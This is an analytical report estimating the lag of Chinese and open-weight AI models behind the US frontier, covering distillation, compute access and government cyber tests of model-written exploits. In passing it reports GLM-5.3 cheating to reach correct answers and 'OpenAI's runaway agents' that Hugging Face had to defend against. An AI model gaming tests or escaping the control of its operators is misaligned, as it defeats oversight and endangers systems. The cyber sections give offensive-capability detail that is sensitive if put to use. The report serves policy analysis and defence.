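
| Compute advantage | Source | Lag from compute alone, if G = 13 |
|---|---|---|
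| 5 times | AI Futures Project | 7.5 months |
| 10 times | Fist and colleagues | 10.8 months |
| 16 times | IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | 13 months |
| 10 to 100 times | Lin Junyang | 10.8 to 21.5 months |

The disagreement is partly about what to count. 80,000 Hours gives the figure of 16 as a ratio between the two countries, and ChinaTalk as one between their leading labs. The AI Futures Project argues that what matters is how much compute goes into a single project, since both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. In its scenario, China pools most of its compute in one national effort, and it expected a lead of only three to six months. Such pooling would shrink the ratio between the leading projects even if each country's total compute stayed the same.

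The formula gives the lag, which equals the forward lead only if R stays the same. If the American advantage itself grows by a factor of k each year, the follower's effective compute grows by only G/k, and

$$\text{forward lead in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln (G/k)}$$

The fourfold disadvantage that remains after distillation corresponds to a lag of 6.5 months. The forward lead is 7.7 months if the American advantage grows by half each year, and 8.9 months if it doubles each year.

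Which of these is realistic depends on how the compute gap is changing. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap had not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hadn't either. The gap in compute used to train individual models had grown, though not dramatically. Epoch AI expected export controls and the American data-centre boom to make it hard for Chinese labs to narrow the gap over the next two to three years. The piece quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap may be "actually widening", though two months after it appeared he promised to match Claude Fable 5 quickly.

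### What distillation is worth

Developers routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of the terms of service.

Distillation is valuable to followers because of how frontier developers now train their models. Models first learn to imitate text, then improve by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms use more than half of their compute for RL and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A model learning by trial and error produces many failed attempts before it finds a good solution, and a follower that trains on the finished solutions doesn't have to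 use compute on those failures.

The best public evidence on the size of the effect comes from DeepSeek, which used its own R1 as the teacher. It trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers and published the results. Epoch AI lists them as follows, counting only the parameters that a model uses for each token:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
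|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests. To reach the same score without distillation, a model would need several times more pre-training compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH. A developer who measured only MATH would conclude that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap irrelevant.

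Epoch AI therefore looked for cases that cover a broader range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute a company needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

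If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the formula gives 3.2 months for a twofold saving, 6.5 months for a fourfold saving and 8.4 months for a sixfold saving. IFP's estimate is in the middle of what "several-fold" could mean. ChinaTalk reports that IFP calibrated its estimate partly on the R1 experiments, so it shares some evidence with Epoch AI's guess and doesn't independently confirm it.

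Saif Khan, a co-author of IFP's August report, has also estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times article puts the current gap at three to six months, so a doubling would add another three to six months. Khan's estimate matches IFP's in relative terms but comes to fewer months because it starts from a shorter lag.

The amount of distillation is better documented than its value. In its first disclosure, in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions, as Toner (2026) recounts in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and focused on coding agents. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them in a campaign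 aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

Even the February figure was large compared with what the R1 experiments needed. Epoch AI estimates that those experiments took around 4 billion tokens and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But 11 times as many messages may not bring 11 times the benefit, since the later ones may largely repeat what the follower's model has already learned. The counts also come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw the practice, and they cover only what Anthropic judged to be distillation.

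The aims of the two largest campaigns do fit the pattern of test results, a connection ChinaTalk also draws. Chinese models are closest to the frontier in coding and agent work, as Kimi K3's scores showed, and further behind in research mathematics. The fit is suggestive, but Chinese developers would have put effort into coding anyway, because their customers pay for it.

Distillation also becomes less useful as a follower catches up, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly ever lead to overtaking. If ByteDance kept up with Moonshot and Alibaba under this ban, that would be evidence that distillation matters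 less than IFP thinks, though not conclusive evidence, because ByteDance has more data and money than most of its Chinese rivals.

### The other ways of following

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Distillation is one form of drafting. A follower can also use methods the leader has already shown to work, buy training material after the price has dropped, read published research and hire people who know how the leader does things. ChinaTalk also lists espionage.

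Proven methods save a follower from failed experiments. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to put its effort. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute.

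Frontier developers pay a premium for new data sets and *RL environments*, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Sellers often offer the same products more widely some months later for far less, which creates a second-hand market. ChinaTalk describes two hypothetical labs that are identical except that one waits a few months and pays a tenth of the price. That lab gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else.

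These channels don't eliminate the delay. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need a new training run, which might take three months. A follower that first has to work out the method takes longer. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they are clearly not just copying finished recipes. People also move in both directions between American and Chinese labs, and each side can easily read the other's papers.

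Nobody has measured how many months these channels save. ChinaTalk suspects that following the United States saves China somewhat more time in total than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation. Adding that saving to the current lag gives ChinaTalk's December 2026 estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States.

That figure is probably too low for a follower cut off from American ideas, which would have older algorithms as well as fewer chips. It is almost the same as IFP's estimate from compute alone. If that estimate works like the formula above, it assumes that the follower already uses today's algorithms and is held back only by having fewer chips.

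The formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If training compute alone grows 4.5 times a year, a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had 22 months ago. If its algorithms were also 22 months old, its capability would be 22 months behind. Chinese labs that could not learn from the leader at all would still make many of the same discoveries themselves, so their lag should be between 13 and 22 months. The estimate of 13 to 14 months fits a narrower case, in which Chinese labs lose access to American models' outputs but can still read, hire and imitate.

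### Efficiency as an alternative explanation

IFP attributes the whole difference between 13 and 6.5 months to distillation. Some or all of it could instead come from Chinese labs using their chips better. Under the formula, a lab that gets twice as much out of each chip as its American rivals gains 3.2 months.

There is good evidence of Chinese ingenuity. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan cites Moonshot's hybrid attention design, which handles texts of up to a million tokens using much less compute and memory. He also cites Alibaba's work on *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save space. DeepSeek developed a widely admired attention mechanism. By Epoch AI's estimates, training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of a speculative figure for OpenAI's o1.

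A plausible reason for it is that a lab short of chips has to look for savings, and can try risky methods because it loses less when a run fails. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to the Hindustan Times article, so a lack of talent is unlikely to prevent this.

Epoch AI replies that efficiency narrows the gap only if the follower gains more than the leader. If both sides adopt a method that halves the cost of training, a tenfold compute gap is still tenfold. It then gives several reasons to expect the leaders to gain at least as much:

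- Most of the compute that AI companies buy goes into experiments, so a lab with more of it can test more ideas.
- Some inventions, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, save more the larger the training run is.
- American labs can pay for the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.
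- Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, produced the Transformer, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models.

The comparison of R1 with o1 is also weaker evidence than it looks because DeepSeek built R1 after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek's lower compute use therefore belongs under imitation, and R1 doesn't show that DeepSeek could have made the discovery itself with a tenth of the compute.

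Epoch AI has the better argument about who invents faster, but that argument does not show that distillation accounts for the whole 6.5 months. The total is much better established than each cause's share of it. If the figures of 16 and 13 are right, the observed lags show that Chinese labs make up for roughly a fourfold shortage of effective compute. Distillation could give them a factor of two, with efficiency and proven methods together giving another factor of two. In that case, ending distillation completely would add only about three months to the lag.

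### What changed in autumn 2026

Chinese labs get most of their compute from the United States. Fist and colleagues wrote in August that the US produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. They attribute the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and compute rental. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

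Rental is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to Nvidia's best chips. Export controls prevent Nvidia from selling them these chips, but they could legally rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. Tencent has such a deal with Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese companies use rented chips for their best models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand and used data illicitly obtained from American labs.

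In late November Tom's Hardware reported delays at Zhipu (Z.ai) and the tighter rules on renting chips abroad. The full effect of those rules is still to come, since ChinaTalk wrote in December that the rented compute "could be getting cut off soon". Any delay at Zhipu matters to the July forecasts because Zhipu's trend line was the steepest of the three.

If Chinese labs lost the two-thirds of their compute that 80,000 Hours expects to come from American chips, the lag would grow by five months according to the formula. Losing a quarter of their compute would add a little over one month. These figures are only a rough guide, because losing a source of chips doesn't remove the models already trained on them or the chips already in China.

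The second change is that the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers, automatic filters that flag attempts to extract training data. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model classifies as distillation and refuses to answer. It says that early evidence shows distillers collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, and that the measures may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. How long these effects will last is disputed.

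The value of distillation does not fall in proportion to the amount of data. If MiniMax obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, a tenth of that would still be more than twice what the R1 experiments used, while a hundredth would be a quarter of what they used. The claimed range therefore covers both a modest setback and a serious one. The remaining data should also be less useful without the full reasoning. But a follower keeps whatever it collected before the autumn, so models released in early 2027 may show little of the effect.

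The defences may also affect some followers more than others. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent labs distil because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can get it from their parent's other businesses. It also said that Anthropic had not caught any of the latter distilling, which was true until the Alibaba disclosure. Still, Alibaba has an alternative source of data that Moonshot and Zhipu lack. Since Alibaba and ByteDance keep some or all of their best models closed, successful defences could leave open-weight models further behind than Chinese models as a whole.

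### Could the gap grow to nine months?

Tom's Hardware's figure of up to nine months can be tested against IFP's estimate by changing one input at a time. The table starts from a 16-fold compute disadvantage, which distillation reduces to fourfold, and uses a growth rate of 13 times a year.

| Change | Remaining disadvantage | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 6.5 months |
| Chinese labs lose a quarter of their compute | 5.3 times | 7.8 months |
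| Chinese labs lose half of their compute | 8 times | 9.7 months |
| Distillation recovers a factor of two instead of four | 8 times | 9.7 months |
| They lose a quarter of their compute and distillation recovers a factor of two | 10.7 times | 11.1 months |
| Distillation stops completely | 16 times | 13 months |

The lag would reach nine months if Chinese labs lost about 40 per cent of their compute, or if the gain from distillation fell from fourfold to a little over twofold. Both are plausible, and smaller losses of each would be enough if they happened together. If the rules on renting compute and the defences against distillation both worked as intended, the lag would be well over nine months by this estimate.

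The two changes also reinforce each other, which the table leaves out. DeepSeek's results show that a small model can learn less from a large teacher than a larger one can. Fist and colleagues conclude that limits on chips also reduce what Chinese labs can gain from distillation. A lab that lost half its compute and had to train smaller models would therefore lag by more than 9.7 months.

On the other hand, part of the 6.5-month lag may come from efficiency and proven methods, which neither measure affects. If distillation gives only a factor of two today, halving its benefit on a log scale, to 1.4, would lengthen the lag from 6.5 to about eight months.

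The lag can't reach nine months quickly either, because it grows by at most one month per month. It could rise from six and a half months at the end of November to nine in mid-February 2027 at the earliest, and only if no Chinese model improved on the record in the meantime. The second half of 2027 is more realistic, and nine months seems a reasonable central guess for that period if the US enforces the rental rules and the defences partly work. If neither happens, the lag should stay near seven months.

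Even if the forecast is right, Chinese developers could match a model released today in less than nine months. Suppose the lag grows steadily from 6.5 months to nine over a year. In those 12 months, Chinese models would make the progress that took the frontier 9.5 months. At that pace, they would reach today's frontier in 8.2 months. Only models released later would have a forward lead of nine months or more.

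AI itself could also lengthen the lead, because American developers can run more of the best models to speed up their research. Epoch AI described this effect in April as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests it may already be widening the gap. In the formula, it would act like a compute advantage that grows every year, so the forward lead would lengthen before much of the change appeared in the measured lag.

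### Money

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, expects limited funding to hold open-weight labs back. The figures support this for the startups. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and giving models away makes it hard to earn more. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

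If compute were proportional to revenue, the average company among the six would have a thirtieth as much as the average of the two American companies. Under the formula, that ratio implies a lag of 16 months before any help from distillation, three months longer than IFP's ratio of 16 implies. In practice, investors and parent companies cover much of the difference. AI revenue hardly limits how much compute Alibaba or Tencent can buy, but it eventually limits a startup that depends on investors.

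Lack of money can slow open-weight models in two ways. A lab may train a weaker model because it can't afford the compute, or it may train a strong one and sell access instead of publishing the weights. The second is quicker and harder to predict. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but was backing away from them by early 2026, while Baidu moved toward them after R1. Alibaba recently moved in the same direction as Meta by withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max. Withholding weights lengthens the open-weight lag without making any Chinese model worse.

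But the open-weight frontier depends only on the best open-weight model, so one company with enough money and a reason to publish can move it. Amazon has the money and has released the open-weight Ergo, but in early December Ergo was almost three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best open-weight models still come from startups such as Moonshot, which are the companies most exposed to a funding shortage, the rental rules and the defences against distillation. A nine-month lag is therefore more likely for open-weight models than for Chinese models in general.

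## Cyber capability: a measured lag beside an unfinished catch-up

These estimates all concern general capability, but many people who ask about the lead are worried about one skill, attacking software. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it is so good at this, and network defenders want to know when anyone will be able to download an equally good model. The lag to measure here is that of open-weight models, because a Chinese company that matched Mythos Preview but kept the weights private could still monitor requests, block some of them and ban users, which is no longer possible once the weights are public.

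A general index can't give the date, even with a standard correction, because some models are better at hacking than their overall scores suggest and others are worse. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by 6.1 months overall but by only 4.3 months in cyber capability, where it was level with Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, Kimi K3 had general scores close to the frontier but weak results in hacking.

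### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested each model on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and eight call for ten or more years of experience.

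They also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 4 months older | level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| The Last Ones | level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

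AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is the lag of GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, reads the narrowing as a warning that models nobody can control are gaining on those that developers can control.

The longer lag on the simulated network is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks, but a whole operation is closer to what defenders fear than a single puzzle, so I would not discount the seven-month lag. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which probably makes them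 look slightly less capable than they are.

### Why the study is not a forecast

AISI calls the result on the narrow tasks "not predictive" of whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models came out in April 2026, while the best models GLM-5.2 had matched were from February. A jump at the frontier doesn't affect the measured lag until followers reach it, so AISI's four-month figure doesn't show how long open-weight developers will need to advance beyond the February level.

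Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives an idea of how long that stretch is. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate version of Epoch AI's index, the Cyber ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

If open-weight models kept improving at the frontier's old pace, they would need the usual lag plus the length of the jump:

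| Target | Lag | Jump | Forward lead | Open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4 to 7 months | 7 months | 11 to 14 months | March to June 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 to 7 months | 3 months | 7 to 10 months | November 2026 to February 2027 |

This is rough because the lag and the jump come from different sets of tests. Uncertainty about the jump alone widens the first forecast to between 7 and 20 months. Mistaking AISI's lag for a forward lead would put the arrival of an open-weight Mythos between August and November 2026.

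### Kimi K3: an average, a best run and a threshold

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, while Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and it earns partial credit for the stages it reaches. The highest stage gives an attacker control of the target.

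The table adds the American average on ExploitBench from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers would not get these results from the public versions.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, highest stage reached | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
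| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was far behind on both averages, but its lag in time may have been short. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had already placed level with Opus 4.6 from February. If GLM-5.2 also matches Opus 4.6 across these tests, K3 was at most 5.3 months behind when Moonshot announced it. The score gap was wide because frontier scores had risen steeply in those months.

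By its best run, K3 had caught up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in AISI's tests in April, and K3 completed it less than four months later. The average hides this, because the other nine runs stopped at around step 15. An attacker who can simply try again cares about the best run. With a success rate of one in ten, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success:

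$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 52\%$$

Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46. However, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 44 per cent. The simulated network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network the first failed attempt might alert someone.

Measured by the severity threshold, K3 had not caught up at all. Its 32 per cent is all partial credit, which may be worth little to someone who needs control of the target. Such a threshold can also make a trailing model look harmless until shortly before it becomes dangerous, because its count stays at zero while it improves on the earlier stages.

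Which of these measures to use should depend on the threat. For a criminal with thousands of poorly defended targets, one success in ten is enough. For an attack on well-maintained software, the threshold is more informative. The averages are best for following a trend, but they are the least useful measure for judging whether a particular danger has arrived.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains K3's uneven skills. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about programming but little about exploits. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the gap should last only until a Chinese developer finds another way to train hacking skills.

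### GLM-5.3 and the level of Mythos Preview

The next candidate arrived within a month, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. A month after Z.ai released them, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) stated that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

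Their main evidence is another run of ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 developed complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. On this measure, Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted 4.7 months, from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

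These counts are hard to reconcile with the July test, in which the leading American models reached the highest stage on 20 of 41 flaws. Mythos Preview's 56 of 410 is equivalent to fewer than six of 41. Either Anthropic tested under harder conditions or the July leaders were much stronger than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3's result can't be compared with the July leaders' results.

The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole operations. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It therefore succeeded in at most 23 per cent of all runs, and in fewer if some runs of those three scenarios failed. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview as succeeding in 29 per cent of runs on the same benchmark. The scenarios may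 have changed between the two tests, but this is some evidence that GLM-5.3 was still behind.

| Yardstick | Best open-weight result | Mythos Preview | Had the lead ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, at least one complete run | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | first to complete it | Yes, in under 4 months |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3, 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 | Roughly, after 4.7 months |
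| Irregular's scenarios | GLM-5.3, at most 23% of runs | 29% of runs | Probably not |
| Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3, level with the frontier 6 to 7 months earlier | 7 months above trend | Probably not |

The verdict in the last row depends on a small difference between two estimates. Barry's estimate of six to seven months, counted back from late August, points to the frontier of late January or February, before Mythos Preview. CAISI's September estimate was about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Counted back from the same date, that points to late April, after Mythos Preview. But if CAISI measured the distance between trend lines, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, its figure doesn't imply a match with Mythos Preview, which was well above the trend.

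Memory could also have helped GLM-5.3. When Irregular had it look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model relied partly on code it remembered from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Closed models do this too. ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, so a newer model has had more opportunity to learn about them. But in tests by Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit, which it can't have done from memory alone.

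Anthropic sells closed models and so benefits if open ones are seen as dangerous, although it says its findings broadly match CAISI's. Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits had probably ended or nearly ended by the end of August, but it probably still led in carrying out whole attacks in October. For exploits, the steady-pace forecast of 11 to 14 months was far too long. Z.ai seems to have repeated the jump after a delay, much as DeepSeek did with reasoning models.

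### How long defenders have

AISI uses the term *preparation time* for the period in which defenders can use the most capable closed models before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. It starts when defenders get access, so it can be shorter than the forward lead:

$$\text{preparation time} = \text{forward lead} - \text{delay before defenders get access}$$

The delay was close to zero for partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders. They had Mythos Preview for up to 4.7 months before GLM-5.3 and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Organisations outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview directly in that time, and benefited only if a partner found flaws in software they used and the supplier fixed them.

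After someone finds a flaw, someone also has to write the fix, distribute it and install it on every affected machine, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In an October report listed on its page on open-weight models, Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 built working exploits from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders may therefore gain less than they expect from the preparation time if they use it to publish fixes but not to install them faster.

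The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends dealing with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it also advises taking unneeded services off the internet, disconnecting old systems that can't be patched, and keeping tested backups. The agency's Peter Haigh concedes that none of this is new. Much of it works against attacks no one has thought of yet, which matters when the release date of the next open-weight model is uncertain.

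The level of cyber capability to prepare for keeps rising. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months building the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

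The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, the testers had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, so its lead at this level was about three months old when AISI published the result. Open-weight models would match it between late January and early April 2027 if they took between 4.7 months, as they did with exploits, and seven months, the upper end of Epoch AI's range for the lag. This is little more than a planning assumption, because nobody has published an open-weight model's score on Zero Energy.

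### Lambert's case against the alarm

The announcement of Mythos Preview prompted calls to restrict open-weight models before one of them matched it. Nathan Lambert responded the same week in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalls that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 passed. His main objection is that the calls turn a specific worry about hacking into a general case against open models. He also argues that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology while others kept building them.

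Lambert also doubted that downloading the weights would be enough. A user also needs the software that lets the model operate tools, and nobody outside Anthropic knew how much of Mythos Preview's skill came from that software. The hardware is another requirement. Lambert guessed that such a model might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end chips, at around $10,000 a day. With these requirements, an open-weight release would give skilled attackers a better tool, but most amateurs would be unable to run it.

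Lambert's argument about cost has held up least well. Kimi K3, which completed The Last Ones once, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a third of Lambert's guess for Mythos Preview. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices, with 20 minutes of human attention. Lambert is still partly right, because attackers who use Z.ai's service can be watched and those who want privacy have to pay for the chips, although $10,000 a day would not deter a successful ransomware group.

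Lambert was closer to the truth about the delay. He said that open models usually need six to 18 months to catch up, and called this delay a "total blessing" because society can study a capability before it spreads. The delay on exploits was shorter, but he had said that open models would stay fairly close to the frontier in narrow areas of coding, and that hacking might be one. He also accepted that releasing weights might be "morally grey" above some level of cyber capability. By August he was describing GLM-5.3 as a step towards "inevitable proliferation", in a post quoted by traeai.

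Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks both sides are focusing on the wrong level of capability. Most criminal groups aren't held back by any single task, so a model that helps moderately with many tasks, and that they can run privately, could change their business more than one that excels at writing exploits. If so, the lead that mattered ended in June. Epoch AI's findings support part of this. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and the clear advance in Mythos Preview was in exploiting them. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

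The dispute is also about the defensive value of open models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, when it launched GLM-5.3, argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Restricted access does leave these groups little or no time to prepare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

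Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face isn't a typical defender, since few organisations know as much about running open models. A free model helps a hospital only if someone there has the time to use it and the authority to take a vulnerable system offline.

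## Unreleased models and the choice of dates

The cyber estimates measure Claude Mythos Preview's lead from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model. By then Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for six weeks. Counting from their first day of use would make each estimated lead six weeks longer without changing the date when Chinese developers match the model.

A lead needs a start date for the frontier model and an end date for the model that matches it. There are up to six dates to choose from for each:

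| Date | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | unclear | unclear |
| First internal use | 24 February 2026 (early version) | unclear |
| Restricted release | 7 April 2026 | none announced |
| Public release | none (Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June) | 16 July 2026 |
| Independent government test | April 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Publication of weights | none | 27 July 2026 |

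At the end of training, the capability exists, but nobody is using it yet. A restricted release gives selected customers access to it. An independent test shows outsiders that the capability is real, but the result can come months after release, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

Estimates of the lag are normally based on the public release dates of both the leading model and the one that catches up. Epoch AI's table of open and closed models, for example, lists when each version came out but has no column for internal use.

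### Four start dates for one lead

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is unusually precise about internal use. Early signs during training worried the company, so it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before giving staff wide access to the "first early version" on 24 February. But nearly all the published test results come from the final version, so a model that would score 161 on the ECI may not have existed until March or early April. scaling01 counted from 7 April partly for this reason and partly because the other models' internal dates are unknown.

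Anthropic kept Mythos Preview for selected partners. The closest model it released to the public was Claude Fable 5, which scores 160 on the ECI and came out on 9 June. Even that date is debatable, because the US government imposed export controls on the model three days later, barring foreign nationals from using it (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone until 1 July.

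Suppose a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027, scaling01's central date, and its developer publishes the weights 11 days later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

| Lead counted from | To the Chinese model's release | To its weights |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use, 24 February | 12.4 months | 12.7 months |
| Restricted release, 7 April | 11.0 months | 11.3 months |
| Fable 5's release, 9 June | 8.9 months | 9.3 months |
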